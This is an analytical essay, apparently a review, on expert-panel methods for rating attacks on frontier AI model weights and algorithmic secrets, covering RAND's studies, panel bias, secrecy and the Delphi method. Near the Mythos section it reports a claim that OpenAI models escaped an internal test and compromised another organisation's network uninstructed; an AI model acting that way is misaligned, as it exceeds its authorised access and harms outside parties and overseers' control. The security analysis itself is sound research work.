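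RAND says that opinions on human intelligence varied a lot, yet all five vectors in that category get a 5 at OC5. An average has to reach 4.5 to round to 5. With ten experts, one could say 1 and the other nine 5, for an average of 4.6. If two said 1, the average would be 4.2 and the rating would be 4. So either the experts mostly agreed about top states and differed about gangs and ordinary state operations, or the published scores are not close to averages. It would take the underlying numbers to tell which.

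The experts agreed that insiders are a major risk, although their opinions on bribery and planted employees varied. People can share a worry about insiders and still disagree about who could recruit one.

Nevo and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the experts which security measures a company should take. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more and others slightly less. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed on basic questions. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

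In the interview, the lead author described the optimists slightly differently, as people who think standard industry practice is enough. RAND associates industry best practice with SL2, so this view is even more optimistic than the one in the published study. According to the lead author, known breaches clearly rule it out. The pessimists overstate their case only slightly, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. Unlike in the ratings, evidence here can count against both sides, since a single well-kept secret refutes the claim that nothing works.

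The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The lead author supports a small number with a calculation. If a company gives 50 people full access and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If it could be 99.9 percent sure of each, the chance would be about 95 percent. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on one probability, which nobody has measured, and on whether employees' decisions are independent.

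### Nine, eight or about a dozen

The ratings have one use that RAND itself emphasises, which is to identify attacks that only a state could carry out. Nevo and colleagues give the number of these as eight in the main text and as "about a dozen" in the summary. In the published table, nine vectors score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5:

- planting a deliberate weakness in an access control product
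- model extraction, or working out a model's weights from its answers
- side-channel attacks
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into physically protected hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement
- exploiting leverage over the company as a whole

RAND probably reached eight by counting the vectors that become feasible at OC4. That would exclude military takeover, which still scores 1 at OC4 and only reaches 2 at OC5. The exclusion is slightly awkward, because Nevo later picked military takeover as the most obvious example of an attack that only states can carry out.

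"About a dozen" is harder to reconstruct. Raising the threshold for "feasible" from 20 to 40 percent gives ten vectors if the attack has to become feasible at OC4, and 17 if OC5 is enough. The figure may be left over from an earlier draft. If so, about three vectors crossed the 20 percent threshold as RAND revised the ratings, which would be a useful sign of how stable the ratings are.

The difference matters because a company aiming for SL3 may ignore attacks that score 1 at OC3. A reader who relies on the summary will therefore think that such a company can ignore three more attacks than it really can. The study's conclusion also gives the number of experts as 31 instead of 32, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later described the 2024 method as having five steps, one more than RAND listed, but these discrepancies are harmless.

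### How close this comes to a Delphi study

RAND's procedure resembles the Delphi method in that experts gave scores, saw provisional results and could respond. It differs in some important ways:

| | Delphi method | RAND's 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | Experts answer the same questions separately | Most experts covered a minority of the vectors |
| Feedback | Experts see a summary of the group's answers | Experts saw RAND's tentative scores |
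| Identity | Experts are anonymous to each other | Experts met in workshops |
| Last step | Experts revise their own answers | Experts suggested changes, and RAND settled the scores |

The difference in the last row matters most. At the end of a Delphi study, each expert has a final answer, so the analyst can report how far apart the answers are and how much they moved between rounds. In RAND's study, the experts corrected a shared draft, which produced a final draft but no final answer from each expert.

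Correcting a draft has an advantage when experts' knowledge is very unequal, as it is here. If nine of ten experts have never heard of a tool that governments use and the tenth has used it, the nine would outvote the tenth in every round of a Delphi study that shows only the median. In a workshop, the tenth can explain the tool, at least if the information isn't classified, and the others may change their minds. But a confident person who is wrong can persuade a room in the same way, and readers can't tell from RAND's published scores which happened.

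RAND could have kept the workshops and still learned this by asking everyone to write down their scores privately before and after the discussion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did part of this in their study of algorithmic secrets, where participants completed a structured assessment before the workshop.

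## The RAND workshop on algorithmic secrets, and other interview-based assessments

RAND ran its method again in 2025, this time for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results in July 2026, fourteen months after the study's central workshop. The study isn't an independent check on the 2024 one, because it came from the same organisation, reused the five attacker classes and had Sella Nevo, the 2024 lead author, on its team. RAND doesn't mention whether any expert took part in both. The new study does show which weaknesses in the procedure RAND fixed.

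### Homework, a workshop and eight interviews

Two weeks before the workshop, RAND sent the participants a short set of worksheets that introduced the main definitions and asked them to rate how feasible each attack is and how well various defences work. Ten of the 20 experts met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. RAND also interviewed eight experts online for 45 minutes each, using a standard set of questions.

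Researchers then coded the notes and transcripts, tagging passages with labels from a fixed list to compare what different people had said about the same subject. Finally, RAND asked for comments on the draft framework from the participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers.

The two studies differ in what they did and in what they published:

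| | 2024 study (model weights) | 2026 study (algorithmic secrets) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 | 20 |
| First ratings | Experts filled in or corrected a table | Experts filled in worksheets before the workshop |
| Interview questions | Informal, printed in full | Standardised, not printed |
| Labels for coding the discussions | None published | Published with definitions |
| Feasibility ratings | All 190 printed | Described in words |

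The worksheets are the biggest improvement. Experts first answered separately on blank forms, so they couldn't simply leave someone else's score in place, as they could in 2024. But RAND calculated its results from the worksheets and workshop exercises together and didn't publish how much the discussion changed experts' answers, so readers can't tell whether the workshop corrected mistakes or spread them.

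The homework may also have been too long to do carefully. Rating the feasibility of 44 attack vectors for five attacker classes takes 220 answers, before any questions about defences. Either the "short" assignment covered only part of this or people answered very fast. RAND also added six of the vectors after experts called for defences that no vector on the 2024 list required. If they did so at the workshop, nobody can have rated those six beforehand.

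RAND anonymised the responses before analysing them and deleted the recordings after checking the transcripts. This protects participants' identities from readers and probably made people more candid. Participants could still identify each other during the workshop, and anonymising the responses can't have hidden them very well from the researchers, since the panel had only one specialist each in AI research, AI safety, supply chain attacks and radio-based attacks.

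### What the published labels reveal

Readers can examine the codebook, the list of labels, more closely than any other part of the method. It has twelve labels for types of attack, far fewer than the 44 vectors, and a single label covers everything from bribery to surveillance by human agents. The coded discussions can therefore support a claim that experts worry about human intelligence operations, but they can't show whether experts worry about bribery or planted employees.

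Some label definitions already contain a judgment. The one for military takeover refers to "low-probability, high-impact scenarios", so a researcher using it has classed the attack as unlikely before reading what the expert thinks. Another label, "personal interest", marks where someone's background or motives seem to drive how important they consider an issue. That would be very useful for judging the ratings, but RAND doesn't report how often researchers applied it. It also doesn't report whether two researchers coded the same transcript and agreed.

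RAND's codebook has labels for six professional roles but none for human intelligence, supply chain attacks or radio-based attacks. In a note below it, RAND explains that it left out some areas of expertise because people who only completed worksheets weren't part of the coding. All three of the panel's human intelligence specialists therefore seem to have completed worksheets without joining the workshop or giving an interview.

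Yet RAND reports that workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. If the inference is right, this view came mainly from security engineers, security managers and hardware experts. They may well be correct, since people who run security teams see colleagues leak information. But the record doesn't include the specialists' reasons, so it is also hard to tell where RAND heard the intelligence side of the dispute over physical security.

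### Two descriptions of the same scale

RAND describes the feasibility ratings in two incompatible ways. According to the methods chapter, RAND converted yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. According to the chapter on attack vectors, experts rated every attack for every attacker class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), using an adapted version of the 2024 method.

The simplest explanation is that the second passage describes the converted scores loosely. But RAND took numbers from both the worksheets and the workshop exercises, so the worksheets may have asked yes-or-no questions while the exercises used the longer scale. In that case, RAND would have mixed counts of how many people think an attack is feasible with judgments of how feasible it is.

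Even if every answer was a yes or a no, the score depends on how the answers were converted, and RAND doesn't give the rule. Suppose three of 20 experts say that amateurs could carry out some attack. Two conversion rules seem natural. One divides the share of yes answers into five equal bands, and 15 percent falls in the lowest band, so the score is 1. The other stretches the share evenly between 1 and 5, which gives 1 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.6, or 2 after rounding. Under the 2024 rule that anything above 1 counts as feasible, a company would prepare for amateurs only if the second conversion was used.

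The full scores might settle this, and RAND directs readers to Appendix D for them. But that appendix contains no scores, and the study's list of tables doesn't include a table of them either. Appendix D illustrates compartmentalization, the division of secrets so that each employee knows only some of them. Its example is an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs information from another team under progressively stricter rules.

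RAND also promises detailed descriptions of the worksheets in the later appendices, but none of the appendix titles match. A draft probably included an appendix with the worksheets and scores, which was apparently left out by accident, and the peer review of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' report didn't catch the omission. As a result, outsiders can't see the questions or the answers.

### Gap scores

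The study's new "gap score" compares how capable the experts think an attacker is with how strong they think the defences are. If an attack scores 4 for criminal gangs and the defences at the matching level score only 2, the level is too weak and RAND should add defences. If the scores are reversed, the level may demand more than necessary. RAND used these gaps to adjust its five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets.

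This is more systematic than the 2024 procedure, which looked at attack ratings first and then adjusted the defences in consultation. However, a gap between two group averages can hide how each expert's two ratings relate. Suppose ten of 20 experts say that a gang could carry out an attack, and ten say that the defences would stop it. The gap is zero, so the level looks right. But if the ten who trust the defences are the same ten who thought the attack infeasible, then every expert who thinks the attack is feasible expects the defences to fail. RAND could avoid this by calculating each expert's gap and then looking at how the gaps are spread.

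### Results that are hard to compare with 2024

In the summary, RAND reports that participants rated human intelligence threats and other non-cyber risks as highly feasible for all five attacker classes. Two years earlier, RAND had given all five human intelligence vectors a 1 for amateurs and for lone professionals. All three supply chain attacks also scored 1 for amateurs in 2024, but in the new study attacks through open-source software scored highly for every class. Hardware tampering remained much harder for the two lowest classes.

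The target explains some of this change. An amateur may overhear a training technique in a bar but can't steal terabytes of weights that way. Several of the new vectors are also easy, such as getting a former employee to talk. But the experts, the scale and the year changed too. If the scores were public, a reader could compare a vector that appears on both lists, such as bribery. A score of 1 for amateurs in both studies would mean the new vectors had produced the change, while a jump to 4 would suggest the new panel or scale had.

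The summary also seems to go further than the findings behind it. RAND's examples of attacks that even amateurs can carry out are exposed credentials, configuration mistakes, former employees, social engineering and software supply chain compromise. Only former employees belong to the human intelligence category, and the examples don't include bribery, extortion or planted employees.

Comparing the lists row by row would be difficult. RAND writes that it inherited 38 of the 44 vectors, and the 2024 list had 38 in total, but more has changed than the addition of six vectors. The four categories of ordinary computer intrusion went from 15 vectors to 10, the category for nontrivial access to data or networks grew from three to nine, and distillation was removed.

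Readers can check the catalogue of attacks much more easily than the ratings, because RAND supports it with real cases and published measurements. For example, RAND cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day and its own earlier estimate that a zero-day stays publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer finds it.

The experts' main disagreement also differed from the one in 2024, which was about whether the strictest defences would work. In the new study, those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would greatly disrupt research, and those who stressed the disruption mostly accepted the need for security. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth that disruption. A company or a government has to decide this, and knowing more about attackers won't resolve it.

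### Interviews without ratings

Gladstone AI, a US company that advises on AI and national security, interviewed more people than both RAND studies combined. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on twelve months of work and more than 100 specialists to assess the security that a national project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would need. It covers data centres, including their power supply and hardware, and AI developers, including their staff and the signals their equipment gives off.

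The Gladstone study is organised by topic, without RAND's grid of attacks and attacker classes. This suits finding weak points, where one well-placed witness can be enough, but not estimating how likely an attack is to succeed. Interviewees each talked about their own specialty, so they didn't all answer the same question. The large number of interviews is therefore evidence of breadth but little evidence of agreement.

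Gladstone randomised the length of the redactions in the public version. This is sensible because the size of a gap can help someone guess the name or number behind it, but it also means readers can't tell whether a gap hides one word or a page of evidence. A data centre operator can still test a claim about a weak point by inspecting its own building, but most other readers have to rely on two people's judgment of what their sources told them.

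RAND has also published a more transparent interview study. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US systems for making companies follow security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They published their interview questions, and readers can check the case studies without relying on the interviewees because these industries' rules are mostly public.

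The conclusions are harder to check. Mitch and colleagues grade four ways of governing AI security from low to high on how much security they would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how well they would limit the burden on industry. Government-enforced standards get a "high" for security, with a note that they defend against nation-state threats. In the text, Mitch and colleagues claim only that such standards offer the greatest potential for measures that could do so. The difference matters because a company can still lose the weights if a well-enforced defence doesn't work.

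### Grades from outside the company

The security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are the hardest of these assessments to check, because the *Financial Times* reported them from two unnamed sources. Other outlets soon carried the story, including Hindustan Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and ynet in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). This coverage adds little evidence, because ynet's article, like Faisal's, relies on the *Financial Times*. Reuters said it couldn't verify the report.

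One person, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record. She used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves. She told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which supports the lower of the two readings.

According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. If so, RAND collected the ratings, built the levels from them, and then graded companies on those levels from outside.

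The best evidence about Anthropic's security is the company's own assessment. Faisal reports that in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It classed sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-day flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this deserves more weight than two anonymous sources. It also fits a grade just below SL3, since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as gangs, although much depends on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated".

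Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard. It can know this about itself, but it is presumably guessing about OpenAI, as an outside reviewer would be. An outsider can learn some things about a company's security from its publications and former staff, but it is much harder to tell whether the company has a working programme for catching insiders, one of the measures that first appear at SL3. A review without internal access is therefore least reliable on the question the newspaper's sources left open, whether the two companies reach SL3 or fall just short of it.

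## How the choice of experts and their duty of secrecy shape the ratings

Outside reviewers see too little of a company's security to judge it well, and the people who see more usually work for an organisation with a stake in the result. Many of them have also promised an employer or a government to keep what they know secret. A panel's ratings therefore depend on whom the analyst invites and how much those people are free to explain.

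### Who sat on the two panels

RAND sorted the 32 experts in its 2024 study mainly by employer:

| Group | Experts |
|---|---|
| Senior security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff who specialise in information security | 6 |
| Prominent experts from the security industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who used to work at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
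| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked for leading AI developers and four more had done so earlier, so 18 had ties to the kind of company the study advises. Ten came from AI rather than security. They know how researchers use model weights, which matters when choosing defences, but they probably know no more about wiretaps than anyone else.

The panel seems to have had few specialists in spying, although five rows of the matrix cover human intelligence. All six government experts specialised in information security, and only two people on the panel specialised in insider threats. Other members may have had relevant experience, since someone who left an intelligence agency for a security firm would presumably be counted as an industry expert. RAND thanks 18 experts by name but doesn't give their employers or the rows they rated.

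The mix of experts can change a rating even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the six government experts all give wiretaps a 3 for some class of attacker, and the other 26 experts all give a 1. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1, so a company can ignore wiretaps by that class. If 14 of the 32 experts were from government and six from AI companies, the average would be 1.9, which rounds to 2, and the company would need a defence. Most experts commented on only a minority of the rows, so the mix within each row matters more than the mix of the whole panel, but RAND published only the mix of the whole panel.

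Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described their 20 experts by skill instead. The panel had four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence attacks, three in hardware security, two managers of security products, and one specialist in each of four other fields. It covered spying and hardware better than the other study's panel did. But the list doesn't show how many of the 20 worked for AI developers or had served in government, so readers can't check whether the balance of employers improved. Neither study reports how many of its experts had ever carried out an attack.

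In 2024 RAND asked its interviewees whom else to talk to. This is a sensible way to find experts in a field where secrecy hides who knows what, but people tend to recommend colleagues, who have often read the same reports. A larger pool exists. In July 2025 fifty experts from academia, industry and government met in Washington to discuss how to bring the AI and cybersecurity communities closer together, including on weight security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). But hosts choose whom to invite, and the federation held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

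### What each kind of expert sees

People learn about attacks from different positions, and their jobs give them different reasons to rate an attack high or low:

| Background | Sees well | Rarely sees | Likely pull on the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive operators, who break into systems for a government or a paying client | Which attacks work, including their own failures | Attacks that their rules forbid, such as bribery in a paid test | Up, if they sell tests or take pride in their craft |
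| Defenders | Attempts that they caught, and their own weak spots | Attacks that nobody noticed | Up, to win a budget; down, to protect their record |
| Intelligence officers | Secret operations by foreign states | Daily work inside an AI company | Up, because people blame them for threats they missed; down, to protect secrets |
| Vendors of security products | The same attack on many customers | Attacks that their products can't detect | Up, for attacks that their products stop |

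Operators would be especially useful for RAND's purpose, because they know about attempts that failed, which the public record mostly lacks.

Defenders know about weaknesses that outsiders, such as intelligence officers, would probably miss. Experts told RAND that even in heavily protected systems, a few people in operations or the legal department may have "break glass" access, which lets them get past every layer of security in an emergency. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at frontier AI companies increasingly worry that internal coding assistants will show secrets to employees who shouldn't see them.

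Most of the incentives in the table push ratings up. The main exception is probably that managers of AI companies have a reason to rate attacks low, because strict defences are expensive and slow down research. An incentive isn't proof of bias. A vendor who has watched thousands of companies fall for deceptive emails may rate social engineering high because it is a very effective attack. An analyst can look for bias by comparing the rows where an expert has something to gain with the rows where they don't. If people who sell email filters rate social engineering a point higher than everybody else but agree with the panel about wiretaps, they either know more about email or want to sell filters, and the analyst would need to talk to them to find out which.

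### The dispute over shielded rooms

The 2026 study provides the most direct evidence that an expert's background matters. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and rooms shielded to stop electronic signals from leaking out, is necessary or worth its cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered the same measures essential for defending against states.

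Intelligence officers may know of cases that the other experts have never heard of. If so, their view deserves more weight, at least for the two strongest classes of attacker. But they may also find shielded rooms normal after working in them for years, which is not evidence about the threat. The two groups may also agree on the facts and still rate a measure differently, because it can be essential against a top state and still be a poor use of a particular company's money.

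Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could have separated these explanations by asking each group how likely an OC4 operation is to learn something useful from the signals leaking out of an unshielded office, and how much a company would have to lose before shielding was worth buying. If the groups differ on the likelihood, they have different information or different habits. If they differ only on the size of the loss that would justify shielding, they agree on how likely the attack is to work.

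The split is also less certain than it sounds, because the study gives no counts. As an invented example, four of five intelligence experts and five of ten cybersecurity experts might have favoured shielding. Even if background made no difference, a random five of the 15 experts would include at least four of the nine supporters about 29 percent of the time. The dispute was also about defences, so it doesn't show that the two groups would rate the attacks themselves differently, though that seems likely.

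RAND's final levels match the intelligence experts' view, since shielding and soundproofing first appear at the fourth of its five levels for algorithmic secrets. The researchers also relied on their own experience, including in intelligence operations, to identify attacks and defences. That experience is valuable, but a few extra people with one kind of background therefore influenced the result without being listed in the table of participants.

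### Choosing a panel and disclosing interests

A balanced panel doesn't need equal numbers from each profession. It needs enough knowledge in every row of the matrix, from people who don't all have the same interests. Some reasonable minimum criteria would be:

- Each category of attack has at least three raters with first-hand experience, from different organisations.
- At least one of them has carried out such attacks, and at least one has defended against them.
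- No type of employer supplies more than half of the ratings in any row.
- The analyst records who recommended each expert and who declined to take part.

The 2026 panel would fail the first test for supply chain attacks, unless its specialists in other areas had relevant experience that the table leaves out. The 2024 panel might pass in most categories, but RAND published too little to tell. The list of refusals matters because the people with the strictest secrecy duties are probably the most likely to decline.

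Experts should also disclose their current and recent employers, any shares in AI developers or security companies, and any product or policy they have promoted that the ratings could affect. Employees of AI developers often hold shares, so this matters for a panel in which 14 of the 32 members worked for them. The analyst can publish totals, such as "11 of 32 held shares in an AI developer", to keep the experts anonymous.

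Researchers need to disclose their interests too. RAND lists Dan Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 study, as affiliated with Pattern Labs, a private company that works on AI security. Readers can take that affiliation into account, but they know much less about the experts' interests.

### Attacks that only the witnesses know about

An attack could get onto RAND's 2024 list if RAND found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence wasn't public. Several of the AI-specific attacks were included because experts considered them new but likely. RAND used testimony for a small number of advanced attacks by states, and gave similar public examples where it had no direct ones.

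Without the testimony rule, the list would leave out the attacks that states hide best. For example, researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for breaking ciphers, in the late 1980s, but IBM had discovered it by 1974, when the National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it. In 1980, an IBM cryptographer on an expert panel could have warned the others that many ciphers were weaker than they looked, but could not have explained why.

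The value of such testimony depends on whether the witnesses learned about the cases separately. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance beforehand that states have really used some attack. If they have, each expert in a position to know will say so 60 percent of the time, and if they haven't, each will wrongly say so 10 percent of the time. Each independent witness then multiplies the odds by six:

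| Independent sources behind the testimony | Chance that the cases are real |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 98% |

Three experts who all read the same intelligence report belong in the row for one source, because an error in the report would mislead all three. "Multiple experts" in RAND's rule could describe any row except the top one. Some experts may even have been confirming a rumour that the interviewer had passed on from an earlier interview.

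An interviewer can ask how an expert knows about a case without asking for any secrets. The first question is whether the expert took part in the operation, investigated it, read a report or heard about it from a colleague. Many experts could answer at least that. The interviewer can also ask when the expert learned of the case and whether they think others on the panel rely on the same report. An analyst could borrow the rules intelligence agencies use to describe their sources.

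Even first-hand testimony can be hard to interpret. One expert told RAND that classified US government networks with no internet connection have unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year. The rating for isolated networks depends heavily on whether this figure is for each network, which would mean the isolation fails almost daily, or for all such networks combined, which would make failures rare.

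Secrecy can also lower ratings. An official who knows that an attack works may skip that row or answer as an outsider would, because a confident 5 would be a hint that it works. RAND let experts choose which rows to comment on, so the best-informed people may be missing from the rows where they were most needed.

The 2026 study used a looser rule for including attacks. One of its five tests was whether an attack is feasible "and/or" whether there is empirical evidence that it is. Taken literally, an attack could pass this test on the experts' opinion alone, even if nobody had witnessed a real case.

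### Senator Warner's account of the Mythos tests

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made public a claim from a secret source. He told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

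Nobody at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026) could confirm Senator Warner's claim. The four witnesses came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, Warner mentioned it to argue that developers should have to submit their most advanced models for testing before release.

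*The Economist* quoted the sentence, which led social media users to claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, though the agency had reportedly used Mythos to test its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned that "it would be a mistake to read that literally" and regretted not adding caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

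On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a weaker version of the claim. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this doesn't mean it was able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. SecurityWeek ran the AP story under the same headline.

An analyst trying to rate this would get very different results from the two versions. "Almost all" suggests a success rate above 80 percent, which is a 5. The official's version supports no particular rating, because under RAND's definitions an attack succeeds only if it gets the attacker closer to the target, and finding a flaw doesn't do that until somebody uses it. It's also unclear which column to use, because NSA testers with permission to attack have far more in common with OC5 than with an amateur who has access to a good model. In their reported remarks,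 neither Warner nor the official explained whether the testers gave Mythos a starting point inside the networks or how much they helped it.

The story, which many outlets carried, rests on two people, Rudd (as Senator Warner remembered the conversation) and the official. Both may have relied on the same test report. If so, their agreement that Mythos found something quickly is evidence from only one source, and their disagreement about whether it broke in could come from Warner's paraphrase.

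Some experts thought the danger was exaggerated. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos and a related model, Fable 5. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, objected in a letter. They called Mythos "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". This is an argument against restricting one model, but it's compatible with even the strong version of Warner's claim, because if other models are just as good, classified systems are in more danger. The signatories also had an interest in the outcome, since many regularly use AI models for security work.

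The public couldn't assess the government's reasons for the order either. In August the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) criticised the administration for citing an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow finding about how to get past a model's safeguards. The office also said that in July, OpenAI models had escaped an internal test and compromised another organisation's network without being instructed to. That case is better evidence of what AI models can do than the June quotation, because the affected organisation can investigate it independently.

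### How to check reasons that nobody can publish

A government could resolve much of the uncertainty about Mythos without revealing any flaws. It would need to publish whether the model gained access or only found weaknesses, whether it started inside the networks, how many systems the testers tried, and what people did to help it. An expert panel could ask its witnesses for the same kind of summary.

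When even a summary is too sensitive, the expert can give the reasons to a reviewer whom the government has cleared to read them. The reviewer should not work for the expert's agency, and should report publicly whether the evidence supports the claim and how many separate sources the evidence comes from. Each of the two RAND studies had two peer reviewers, and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed both studies. RAND doesn't report whether any reviewer saw evidence that the experts couldn't publish.

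A classified annex is a fuller version of the same idea. The public study contains the ratings, and the annex gives cleared readers the cases behind them. A later panel could then check the reasons instead of starting again from testimony. But many of the people who protect the weights work for AI companies and have no clearance, so they would still have to take the ratings on trust. The agency that owns the secrets also decides who can read them, and might prefer reviewers who agree with it.

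The simplest remedy is to publish two ratings, one from cleared experts and one from everybody else. Suppose three cleared experts rate an attack 4, 4 and 5, and five others rate it 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The combined average is 2.5, which nobody on the panel believes. Separate averages would be 4.3 and 1.4, and a company would know that the people with access to secrets are much more worried. If both groups gave a 1, the company could be a little less concerned. RAND's 2024 categories can't be used to separate cleared experts from the rest, because a former official now working in industry may still hold a clearance.

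If cleared experts rate one obscure attack far higher than everybody else does, a foreign intelligence service may conclude from the gap that the United States has used the attack or caught someone using it. Analysts could reduce this risk by publishing the two averages for each of the nine categories instead of for each row. This would hide the particular attack but still show which categories secret knowledge affects.

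### What AI companies can't say

RAND acknowledges that AI developers have significant information about their security that they can't "effectively or responsibly" share with outsiders. If a company caught someone trying to bribe an engineer last month, its head of security knows something very relevant to the rating for bribery. But mentioning it in a workshop could alert the culprit, worry customers and inform competitors in the room. The head of security will probably just give a high rating without explaining why, so the other experts can't judge how much weight it deserves.

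The companies also have an interest in the ratings. RAND designed its security levels to fit the voluntary safety policies that AI developers publish, so a developer may later have to meet a level that its own staff helped to define. If an attack by criminal gangs could be rated 1 or 2, a security chief who wants a bigger budget might prefer 2, while a research director who wants fewer restrictions might prefer 1. RAND recorded these two kinds of employee separately, so it could have published how much their ratings differed.

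Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, among other things, whether any security measures were assigned to the wrong level. Industry staff are well placed to spot such mistakes, but moving a measure up one level also saves money for every company that aims for the level below. If RAND listed the measures it moved after these comments, with the reason for each move, readers could judge whether the comments were corrections or lobbying.

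Companies could share more if a neutral organisation collected their records. Each developer would report how many attempts of each kind it had detected in the past year, and the organisation would publish only the totals, giving the next panel some facts that no single member could disclose. But there are few leading developers, and if only three took part, each could subtract its own count from the total to learn how many attempts the other two had detected between them. The organisation might therefore have to publish broad ranges instead.

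## Experiments on anonymity, anchoring and group discussion

Even a well-chosen panel can give different ratings depending on what its members see and hear before they answer. Researchers have studied this since the first Delphi exercise, which was also about an attack.

### Seven experts and the Soviet planner

In 1951 RAND asked seven experts to estimate, as a Soviet planner would, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. The study stayed secret for about ten years, until *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described it. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires about a week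 apart. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end.

*Quantification and Utilization of Subjectively Determined Data* (Haynes, 1966) points out that the researchers considered the exercise a success because the experts converged. But nobody has ever learned the right number of bombs, and Haynes adds that in later experiments the experts didn't always converge on the true answer. In 1952 another RAND panel of seven tried to predict that year's US presidential election. After four rounds it settled on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a highly critical review that RAND itself published, cites this as one reason to distrust the method. One wrong prediction is weak evidence, since good forecasters are sometimes wrong, but it does show that a panel can agree on a wrong answer.

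In the early procedure, as Haynes describes it, the researchers passed on data that an expert had asked for and considerations that other experts had raised, but tried to hide the other experts' estimates. Most later versions of Delphi tell everyone the group's median and its quartiles, the two values that bound the middle half of the answers. This difference matters when applying the experiments to attack ratings, because a number can pull people's estimates towards it even if it contains no information.

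### Questionnaires against meetings

The broadest comparison is Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures, so an analyst has more reason to avoid an unstructured meeting than to insist on Delphi.

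These counts treat a narrow win the same as a large one. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea. According to the *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, few studies have tested Delphi's accuracy, and many of those don't describe the relevant conditions. Many studies merely used the method. In their handbook *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) thought there might already be thousands.

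*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports simple experiments at RAND in which students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated facts such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make a reasonable guess.

In one experiment, ten graduate students formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the discussions seven times. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in four.

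In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions separately, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The table shows how the median of all 23 answers changed.

| Step | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the group's median and quartiles | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the small-group discussions | 9 | 3 | 8 |
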